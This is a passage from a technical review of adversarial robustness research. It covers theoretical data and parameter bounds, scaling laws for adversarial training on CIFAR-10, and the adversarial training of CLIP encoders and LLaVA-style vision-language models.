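Researchers have tested few sizes of VLM, so predictions about larger ones often rely on work on image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. A classifier for tiny images takes little compute to train, so researchers can train hundreds and fit a curve to the results. Researchers have also proved theorems about how much data and how many parameters a robust classifier needs.

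### Robust learning can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed a toy problem with two classes. Each "image" has d pixels and a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The image is $y\theta^*$ plus noise, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed pattern with entries of size about 1. The noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of about $d^{1/4}$, so a single pixel gives almost no information about the class, but all d pixels together identify it reliably.

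In this setting, one training example is enough for 99% accuracy on clean images. The learner uses the example, multiplied by its label, as a template w and classifies new images by the sign of their inner product with w. The template is very noisy, but the errors mostly cancel when the learner sums over all pixels.

Under attack they no longer cancel. An attacker who can move each pixel by ε pushes every one of them against the template, which changes the inner product by ε times the sum of the template's absolute values. With one training example, that is roughly $\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot d^{1/4}$, while the signal separating the classes is only about d. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the template by $\sqrt{n}$, so the signal wins once

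$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice, up to a constant factor. They also proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer. If n is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, the expected error under attack is close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The bound doesn't depend on model size, so a larger model could not make up for the missing data.

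If dimension is measured by the number of pixels, the requirement would be about ten times higher for the 336-by-336-pixel images of a LLaVA encoder than for the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, but neighbouring pixels in photographs are highly correlated, so the real dimension is lower. The result also depends on the kind of data. In a second toy problem, where every pixel is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust than to be accurate on clean data, but a classifier that first rounds each pixel to the nearest allowed value needs no extra data. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why robustness is so much easier to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

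Their experiments fit the theory. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalize was specific to attacked images.

Much of the extra data that robustness requires may not need labels, according to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019). The paper splits the error under attack into ordinary error and instability, which is how often a perturbation changes the prediction. Instability can be measured without labels. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for similar toy problems that more data can enlarge the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training, at least up to a point.

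### Fitting data smoothly needs more parameters

The other theorem is about model size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small Lipschitz constant means that a small perturbation can't change the output much. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, they showed that any function that fits the training data closely enough must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

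$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Classically, n parameters are enough to fit n examples. With p = n parameters, though, the bound is $\sqrt{d}$, or 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. Lowering the bound to 1 requires nd parameters, 784 times as many for MNIST.

The argument starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, many distributions satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes almost the same value on almost all inputs. A function with Lipschitz constant L on d-dimensional inputs therefore fits all n labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with p parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit, p has to be at least about $nd/L^2$, so L has to be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

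The theorem assumes isoperimetry (or a mixture of distributions that satisfy it), weights of limited size, and labels that are partly random. Training error must also be below the noise level, so the model must have memorized some of the label noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer could avoid the bound by stopping training before that happens. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and finds that a number of parameters proportional to n, with no factor of d, may be enough.

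Bubeck and Sellke also compared the bound with real datasets, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". For MNIST, they take the effective dimension to be between 15 and 150 and get a minimum of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at only 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust models need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, 10 to 1,000 times more than the robustly trained networks of the time had.

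That estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they assume to be about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, or roughly 2,000. They also cite a published estimate of about 40, which would lower the minimum to about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, a size existing robust networks already had. They give a reason why the relevant dimension could be higher than such estimates, but the theorem gives no reliable minimum size for ImageNet, let alone for a VLM's training data.

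Schmidt and colleagues prove a minimum amount of data for one toy problem, and Bubeck and Sellke prove a minimum number of parameters for a smooth fit. Meeting both minimums does not guarantee that a large model will be robust, because ordinary training does not optimize for smoothness, even if the model could represent a smooth function.

Smoothness on the training data also isn't the same as accuracy on new images under attack, and Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made some progress on it. Let σ² be the noise level, $\hat{R}_0$ the squared error on clean training data, L the Lipschitz constant and ρ the size of the perturbation. They proved that the error under attack is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

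$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat{R}_0} + L\rho\right)^2$$

With σ² = 0.1, $\hat{R}_0$ = 0.02 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.04. The bound is larger for smoother functions. A smooth function that has memorized noisy labels keeps its low training error under attack, but its error on new data can't fall below σ². A large, smooth model that looks robust on its training images may therefore do noticeably worse on new ones.

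### A scaling law for adversarial training

Theory does not establish how robustness improves in practice as developers add data and parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 50,000 training images. The best models classify nearly all of its clean test images correctly, but the highest accuracy under attack was 71% at the time of the study.

They adversarially trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a convolutional network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 is far too small for this experiment, so they used image generators to produce up to 100 million synthetic training images per dataset. They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images, where 0 is a perfect match. Seven generator settings gave FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5. Each network trained on almost every image only once, and the study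 took more than 200 training runs and over 10²² operations.

For a network with N parameters trained on D images, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the loss as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$$B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, the second is the loss that more data would remove, and E′ is the loss that would remain however large the network and dataset became. The loss combines errors on clean and attacked images. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ϵ = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28, where ϵ is an exponent, not the perturbation budget.

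Since α and β are both close to a quarter, making the network ten times larger reduces the first term by a factor of only 1.7, and using ten times more data reduces the second term by about the same factor. Poor data raises the loss floor, from 0.48 with perfect synthetic images to 0.56 with the best ones available. It also makes B′ smaller, so adding more of it reduces the loss less.

To turn loss into accuracy under attack, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

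$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The law makes good predictions slightly outside the range of the fit. The best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeated. The law predicts an accuracy of about 74% for this network, and the measured accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%.

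The law also implies that earlier record holders were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% accuracy, using the same training compute as the previous state of the art, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%. So at a fixed compute budget, a smaller model can be more robust because it leaves more compute for data.

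### The plateau and the cost of approaching it

If N and D grow without limit and the synthetic images are perfect, the loss falls to E = 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. With the best generators Bartoldson and colleagues had, the loss falls only to 0.56, or about 84% accuracy. The often quoted plateau of 90% therefore assumes better synthetic data than the study had.

Getting close to the plateau would take an enormous amount of compute. Training these networks takes about 7,822ND operations. The constant is much larger than the 6 used for language models because D counts whole images, a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions, and adversarial training computes an attack on every image. The table shows the law's predictions for perfect synthetic data, using the published constants and the best split of each compute budget between N and D.

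| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Training images | Predicted accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 78% |
| 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 130 billion | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 3 trillion | 45 trillion | 89% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. That is about 25 million times the compute needed to train a language model with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Increasing compute 100,000-fold, from 10²⁵ to 10³⁰ operations, raises the predicted accuracy by only about three percentage points.

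### Why human accuracy also falls to about 90%

A plateau below 100% could be a flaw in the fit or could mean that some attacked images can't be classified correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

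The average person labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and each person did at least 21% worse than on the originals. If people got all of the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

This happens because an attack with a budget of 8/255 can change what a 32-by-32-pixel image shows. AutoAttack altered one image of a horse so that people saw a different animal. The benchmark still counts "horse" as the only correct answer, so a classifier that agrees with human observers is marked wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid in this sense. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, and in the rest no object was clearly visible. With the invalid images removed, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy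 to 96.46%.

This problem probably gets worse as models become more robust. Faint noise can fool an ordinary network, but an attack on a robust network must change features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks computed on robust networks fooled people more easily, including on larger photographs.

The invalid images are convincing evidence that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark. The match between the human figure of 90.46% and the predicted plateau is weaker evidence. The human figure comes from three people who knew the dataset well, and the attack was aimed at one network. Attacking a different network would have produced different images, and an attack aimed at human vision, if someone could compute one, would presumably have fooled people more often.

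### A steeper price with less data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a more pessimistic estimate. They adversarially trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters, and varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some runs also used a set of one million synthetic images. They then took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and fitted

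$$\text{accuracy} = C \cdot \text{compute}^{0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times more compute raises accuracy from 60% to 61.4%, and going from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times more. Their best network reached 60.14%.

The prediction soon proved wrong. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained used roughly 30 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. The formula predicts about 62% for that much compute, but the network reached nearly 74%. The main difference seems to be data, since Bartoldson and colleagues had hundreds of times more synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noticed that networks trained with extra data gained more from compute, and they recommended studying this further. A pessimistic extrapolation may therefore reflect only what the researchers kept fixed, which here was mostly the supply of images.

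Their absolute numbers may also be somewhat low. When they rebuilt a published training method, they got 59.92% accuracy instead of the reported 63.58%, even after carefully checking the code and settings. That difference is larger than the effect their formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. They also had no confidence intervals, because repeating the runs would have taken too much compute.

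### The record on RobustBench

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the standard leaderboard for such classifiers. The 73.71% network still ranks first on its list for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, but the newest entries date from 2024, so a better unlisted model may exist. Debenedetti and colleagues report a leaderboard accuracy of 44% for the original method by Mądry and colleagues. Progress since then has been substantial, but slow given that CIFAR-10 is the most studied dataset in the field.

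The list also includes models of different sizes trained with the same method. With one method, accuracy under attack rises from 67.31% at 36 million parameters to 70.69% at about 266 million. With another, the same two architectures reach 63.38% and 66.10%. A sevenfold increase in size therefore added about three percentage points, less than switching to the better method added at the smaller size.

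The second-place network is a modified version of the same record network. *MeanSparse* (2024) suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features and reports that this improves robustness. The modified network scored 78.21% under PGD with 50 steps, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, slightly below the original. RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy found by AutoAttack or by stronger attacks that outsiders submit. The five-point gap between two attacks on nearly the same network is larger than the gain from a sevenfold increase in size, so a scaling curve is reliable only if the attack is equally strong at every size.

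### Ordinary training data does much less

All of these networks went through adversarial training. Frontier models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary data, and if that alone made them robust, the resource estimates above would matter less. For comparison, RobustBench includes one WideResNet with ordinary training, which classifies 94.78% of images correctly when they are clean and 0% under attack.

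*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* examines much larger training sets. Its 36 models, which include the encoders CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, were trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. In a fit that separates the effects of data and model size, ten times more data lowers the average attack success rate by 0.46 percentage points, while ten times more parameters lowers it by 12.5 points. Without accounting for model size, ten times more data appears to lower the rate by 3.16 points, but the models trained on more data also tended to be larger.

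With the smaller coefficient, going from a million training images to 22 billion would lower the attack success rate by only about two points. Some comparisons between models suggest that data has a larger effect. Among CLIP models of the same design, those trained on more data were nearly always more robust. How developers selected the data also seems to matter. The best model, the largest DINOv2, trained on 142 million curated images and had a success rate of 10.3%, while SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it. But the models also differ in design and training method, so the coefficients describe this collection of models and may not hold for a developer who changes only one factor.

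None of the attacks used gradients, so even the large effect of model size is no evidence that a bigger ordinary model would withstand PGD.

The study also trained ResNet-50 networks on masked images. The networks became robust to masks of other shapes and at other angles, but not to masks in new colours. Similarly, the text classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained lost their robustness when the attack string appeared in a different place.

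### How far the fitted law can be stretched

The predictions for 10³⁰ operations involve a network about 9,000 times larger than the largest one in the fit and about 450,000 times more images. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three different formulas, which already disagree at 10²⁵ operations. With data from one of their best generators, the formulas predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, or accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79% by the line that converts loss to accuracy.

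The first of these formulas is a power law without a floor. It predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the floors of 0.56 and 0.55 in the other two, so if it is right, their plateau for this data is wrong. All three fit the measured range well, so the data are not enough to tell whether the plateau exists. The two formulas with a floor also give somewhat different plateaus with perfect data, about 90% and 87%.

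The human study supports the existence of a ceiling, but not its exact height. The strong diminishing returns are safer to rely on because they appear both within the measured range and in the RobustBench comparisons.

The law also describes only one type of network, one dataset and one perturbation budget. Results for VLMs suggest that the budget can matter a lot. In the main tests by McDonald and colleagues, longer reasoning did little for weakly robust VLMs, but it clearly helped at a smaller budget of 16/255, even for models without adversarial training. A law fitted at 8/255 could similarly have different exponents at 2/255, where an attack is less likely to make an image invalid.

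### What could apply to vision-language models

The need for large amounts of varied data seems the finding most likely to carry over. Theory, the experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, and the difference between the two scaling studies all support it. A frontier developer has far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, and many of them would be useful without labels if the result by Zhai and colleagues holds more widely. This is one reason to expect more robustness from encoders adversarially trained on web-scale image collections than from briefly fine-tuned ones.

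The numbers themselves are unlikely to transfer to VLMs. The constant of 7,822 applies to WideResNets on tiny images, and the fitted exponents come from networks in which every parameter processes the image. In a LLaVA-type VLM, most of the parameters are in the language model, which receives the image only after the encoder has processed it. Using the VLM's total parameter count in the law, or in Bubeck and Sellke's bound, would assume that the language model's parameters can repair a corrupted encoder output. The comparison of LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gives little reason to think they can.

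The bound also might not apply to frontier models because it covers only models that fit their training data below the noise level. A model that sees most of its examples only once may never fit them that closely.

Invalid images will matter for VLM benchmarks only once the models are much more robust. The best LLaVA model that Malik and colleagues trained answered about 30% of questions about attacked images correctly, far below any limit that invalid images could place on accuracy. That limit may matter sooner for some questions than for others, because a perturbation too weak to turn a horse into a dog might still change a digit on a distant sign.

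The plateau also doesn't carry over to targeted attacks. If an attack changes an image of a horse so much that it looks like a dog, answering "dog" is a reasonable mistake. But if an image makes a VLM write a sentence the attacker chose, or answer a request it should refuse, the model has failed whatever the image appears to show. A 90% ceiling for classifiers is therefore no reason to think that a tenth of such attacks must always succeed.

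## Adversarial training of vision-language models at increasing scale

Work on classifiers suggests that robust training needs a lot of varied data. Researchers have adversarially trained VLMs on amounts of data that differ by a factor of more than 2,000. At the low end, they briefly fine-tune a pretrained CLIP encoder on a few million attacked images. At the high end, they train a new encoder on billions of attacked images with captions, and some then continue adversarial training on the whole VLM.

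The main experiments keep the language model at about 7 billion parameters, so they provide a lot of evidence about how much adversarial training an encoder needs but very little about the effects of increasing the language model's size.

### Fine-tuning a finished CLIP encoder

CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, whose output vectors are directly comparable. To classify an image, a user writes a phrase $t_k$ such as "a photo of a dog" for each class k, and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. If $f_k(z)$ is that similarity for an image z, the fine-tuning method TeCoA uses the loss

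$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z, y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(z)}}$$

where y is the correct class. Adversarial training with this loss changes only φ, and the classes come from ImageNet.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with this loss. It involves only the phrases for ImageNet's classes, so training can distort anything that doesn't help to tell those classes apart. And cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction. TeCoA could double the length of some image vectors and halve others without changing the loss, but LLaVA uses the vectors at full length, so the distortion would reach the language model. They proposed a different loss, called FARE:

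$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original CLIP encoder. Minimizing the loss moves the attacked image's embedding towards the clean image's original CLIP embedding, and it requires no labels. Since the attacker may leave the image unchanged, a loss near zero means that clean images also stay close to their original embeddings. A developer can then put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest.

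For this fine-tuning, Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes over the 1.3-million-image version of ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image, which took only about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. They then swapped the encoders into LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model and averaged its scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. With ordinary CLIP, the average was 76.2 on clean images and 1.0 under attack at 4/255. TeCoA scored 55.2 and 24.0, and FARE scored 65.0 and 26.3. FARE was slightly more robust than TeCoA and lost much less on clean images. Even with FARE, the attack reduced the score by more than half.

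### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

Malik and colleagues argue that FARE and similar methods have a ceiling because they keep the encoder's vectors close to CLIP's. A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ are so similar that an attacker can turn either one into the same image z without exceeding the budget. The encoder gives z a single vector, but FARE asks for that vector to match both $\phi_{\text{org}}(x_1)$ and $\phi_{\text{org}}(x_2)$. By the triangle inequality, the larger of the two losses is at least

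$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left\| \phi_{\text{org}}(x_1) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x_2) \right\|_2^2$$

Ordinary CLIP is so vulnerable because it can give nearly identical images very different vectors, which also means this minimum can be high. Two natural photographs will rarely be that similar, but part of a CLIP vector probably depends on faint patterns that an attacker can erase within the perturbation budget. No encoder could then recover that part from the attacked image. An encoder not trained to match CLIP's vectors could learn to ignore those patterns.

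The experimental evidence for a ceiling is harder to interpret, because the encoders that did better without this constraint also had far more adversarial training. In *Robust-LLaVA*, an earlier study from the same group, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) blame both the constraint and the short training. The two explanations are connected, because FARE's developers kept training short partly to preserve what CLIP had already learned.

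Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. They add a second loss to FARE's, which pulls the vector of an attacked image towards the image's own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They trained on COCO and put the encoder into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Under attack at 2/255, the average caption score was 41.5 with both losses, 39.2 with FARE's loss alone and 30.1 with the caption loss alone. With this little data, removing FARE's loss, which keeps the encoder close to CLIP, made the model much less robust. Staying close to CLIP may therefore help when training data is scarce and become a limit only when data is plentiful.

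DAFT, published in July 2026, improves only slightly on FARE. At 4/255, the largest perturbation tested, it raised the average caption score from 30.6 to 32.7 and question-answering accuracy from 23.6% to 24.5%, while the clean caption score fell from 82.7 to 80.8. Malik and colleagues also tested AdPO, which fine-tunes the encoder by rewarding correct outputs on clean images and penalizing outputs on attacked ones. It did somewhat better than FARE, but both remained weak under strong attacks. Changing the fine-tuning loss has so far made much less difference than the larger training runs described next.

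### Adversarial pretraining on image-text data

The alternative is to make the encoder robust while it first learns to match images with text. AdvXL, a family of large encoders, was an early example. The encoders were first trained on attacked web images, with targets from CLIP's text encoder, and then fine-tuned adversarially on ImageNet.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained an encoder called ΔCLIP on DataComp-1B, a collection of captioned images from the web. For a batch of n images, let $u_i$ be the vector of the attacked image $x_i + \delta_i$ and $v_i$ the vector of its caption. CLIP's contrastive loss, applied to attacked images, is

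$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(u_i,v_k)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(u_k,v_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is low if each image is closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch, and the second is low if each caption is closer to its own image than to the others. The learned temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates matches from mismatches. TeCoA's loss has the same form as the first term, but it compares every image with the same class phrases. In contrastive training, the comparison texts change with every batch and can describe anything people put into captions.

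Wang and colleagues trained the text encoder on clean data beforehand and then froze it. They mixed the original web captions with machine-written ones in equal parts and added a loss for generating captions, which helped in early experiments with both clean and attacked images. Image size and attack strength rose over three stages:

| Stage | Image size (pixels) | PGD steps | Budget | Images seen |
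|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The encoder processed about 89% of the training images in the first stage, at the smallest size and with only two attack steps. Images in this stage have a ninth as many pixels as those in the last, so this order saves a lot of compute. The last stage trains the encoder at the image size that LLaVA-1.5 uses.

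Wang and colleagues then tested the encoders as classifiers, without further training, under two versions of Auto-PGD with 100 steps each and a budget of 4/255. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images from each dataset. The table gives percent accuracy. Stanford Cars contains photographs of car models, and EuroSAT contains satellite images.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Cars, clean | Cars, attacked | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, attacked |
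|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6 | 0 | 79.4 | 0 | 61.4 | 0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 6.5 |
| FARE | 70.8 | 35.4 | 63.8 | 12.7 | 18.2 | 11.1 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 91.7 | 88.0 | 37.8 | 5.0 |

ΔCLIP did much better under attack on ImageNet than TeCoA and FARE, even though those two models were trained on that dataset. The gap was far larger on Stanford Cars, where ΔCLIP lost less than four points to the attack while TeCoA and FARE lost most of their accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that brief fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet, which is consistent with the large drops in clean accuracy that TeCoA and FARE show on other datasets. However, ΔCLIP was the least robust of the three on EuroSAT's satellite images, perhaps because the web contains few captioned images of that kind.

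However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more adversarial training. ΔCLIP uses the H design, which has roughly twice as many parameters as the L design used by the other three. It also takes larger images than TeCoA and FARE and was trained on a different dataset. Its last training stage used attacks at 8/255, while the TeCoA and FARE encoders in the table were trained at 4/255. Any of these differences could account for part of the 17.5-point gap between ΔCLIP and TeCoA on ImageNet.

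### Encoder size or encoder training?

Malik and colleagues' June 2026 experiments separate these factors better. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different encoders and the same 7-billion-parameter language model. Their hardest untargeted test, an ensemble attack at 8/255, is the stronger of the two attacks on FARE described earlier.

The designs in the table, from smallest to largest, are B, L, H and G. Caption scores are averages over COCO and Flickr30k. TextVQA scores are percent accuracy on questions about text in photographs.

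| Encoder | Design | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | L | none | 100.3 | 1.1 | 42.9 | 0 |
| FARE | L | brief, on ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | B | full, on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| AdvXL-H | H | image-text, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 21.0 | 8.1 |
| AdvXL-G | G | image-text, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 22.6 | 9.4 |
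| AdvXLCLIP-L | L | image-text only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | H | image-text only | 100.0 | 44.2 | 42.3 | 17.8 |

FARE scored 13.0 under attack and AdvXLCLIP-L scored 41.6, a gap that encoder size can't explain because the two have the same design. Making the encoder larger without changing its training had a much smaller effect. Going from L to H added 2.7 points to the caption score under attack, and going from H to G added 1.5. The extra stage of training on ImageNet lowered the score by more than either increase in size raised it. At the H size, the encoder scored 44.2 under attack without this stage and 32.9 with it. Even the G encoder with this stage did worse than the much smaller L encoder without it.

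One likely reason is that ImageNet classification only requires naming an object. An encoder that specializes in this can discard the background, the relations between objects and any writing in the image, all of which a VLM may need. The TextVQA scores support this explanation, since clean accuracy was about twice as high with AdvXLCLIP-H as with AdvXL-H.

Malik and colleagues conclude from the weak results of ViT-B/16 that large-scale pretraining on image-text pairs matters, and that large-scale training on images alone would not be enough. The data do not establish the second claim, because ViT-B/16 is the smallest encoder in the table and was trained only on ImageNet. The study did not test an encoder adversarially trained on billions of images without text, so it cannot separate the effect of the captions from the effect of the number of images. The harm done by the ImageNet stage is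 better evidence that the training task matters, because that comparison is between encoders of the same size.

They also found a low-compute way to predict which encoders will work. They fit a matrix that maps a robust encoder's vectors as closely as possible onto CLIP's, then classify attacked images with the mapped vectors and CLIP's text encoder. AdvXL encoders stayed robust in this test, while encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, including the fairly large ConvNeXt-L, did much worse. A developer could run this test on many candidate encoders before building a VLM with any of them.

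### Adversarial training of the whole model

Malik and colleagues started with a robust encoder and applied the adversarial training described earlier to the VLM itself, during LLaVA's second training stage. They kept the encoder frozen and updated the projection and the language model. For the language model, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

This raised the average caption score under the ensemble attack from 41.6 to 43.5, and question-answering accuracy by 4.3 points. Replacing FARE with AdvXLCLIP-L had raised the two measures by 28.5 and 11.7 points, so most of the robustness came from the encoder's pretraining. The caption gain was measured on two sets of 500 images and may be partly chance, but the question-answering gain looks more reliable. Against a single run of Auto-PGD at 8/255, which is a weaker test, the gains were 1.2 and 1.5 points, so using that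 test alone would have suggested that this stage had little benefit.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ΔCLIP and the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. They compared a VLM trained normally on top of ΔCLIP to two adversarially tuned versions. The scores below are CIDEr for COCO and Flickr30k and percent accuracy for VQAv2, and the attacks use a budget of 8/255.

| Training of the VLM | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | Flickr30k, clean | Flickr30k, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
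|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 120.1 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 44.6 | 74.8 | 41.1 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 116.6 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 47.2 | 73.8 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 66.0 | 45.0 | 69.5 | 52.4 |

Here too, question answering improved more than captioning, at least when training used the larger budget. On Flickr30k, training at 8/255 lowered the score on clean images by 14 points and raised the score under attack by only 0.4. Training at 4/255 gave smaller but more even gains, with little loss on clean images.

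These scores under attack are higher than those of Malik and colleagues, but the two sets aren't comparable. LLaVA with FARE scored 30.4 on COCO at 8/255 in Wang and colleagues' test and 17.9 in Malik and colleagues' test. The two studies used different image samples and different image sizes for the FARE encoder, so comparisons within each study are safer.

The two groups also disagree about whether to keep training the encoder at this stage. Malik and colleagues found that updating it lowered the caption score under the ensemble attack from 43.5 to 35.1, although the clean score rose slightly. They conclude that a short adversarial run on VLM data damages what the encoder learned in its much longer pretraining. Wang and colleagues did update the encoder, at one twentieth of the base learning rate, and still gained robustness. The low learning rate may have prevented the damage, but Wang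 and colleagues don't report a run with a frozen encoder, which might have done better.

Other ways of adding adversarial training did not help much. When Malik and colleagues also used it in LLaVA's first stage, which trains only the projection, the caption score fell from 43.5 to 42.0 and question accuracy rose from 30.2% to 30.7%. Using five PGD steps instead of three gave 42.7 and 29.8%, and one step gave 42.1 and 27.3%. Once the encoder is robust, a fairly weak training attack seems to provide most of the benefit.

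### Why the same training fails on ordinary CLIP

With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the same procedure lowered the average clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and clean question accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. It also left the model with no useful robustness. Under the ensemble attack, the model scored 1.3 on COCO captions and 0.4 on Flickr30k. Even under easier attacks, it did worse than before the training. In a single run of Auto-PGD at 4/255, its average caption score fell from 9.6 to 3.3.

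Wang and colleagues report the same failure when they tried adversarial tuning with ordinary CLIP, which produced a "completely crashed model". Two groups with different code and encoders therefore agree that the method needs to start from a robust encoder.

Malik and colleagues suggest that the training destabilizes the connection between images and language. A more specific explanation is plausible: the language model learns to rely less on the image and guess a typical answer from the prompt. Because the encoder is frozen, an attacker can change CLIP's output so much that it carries little reliable information about the picture. The language model can't recover that information, so guessing is the easiest way to lower its loss on attacked images. This would also hurt performance on clean images, which did drop. Replacing the image with an unrelated one and measuring how much the answers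 change would test this explanation.

Freezing the encoder may not be the whole explanation, because the recipe of Wang and colleagues normally trains it. FARE does make the same ordinary CLIP encoder somewhat robust, in two passes over ImageNet. Its loss gives the encoder a fixed target for every image, whereas adversarial tuning of the VLM trains the encoder only on the words of the answer, through a language model that is changing at the same time. This suggests making the encoder robust before training the rest of the VLM.

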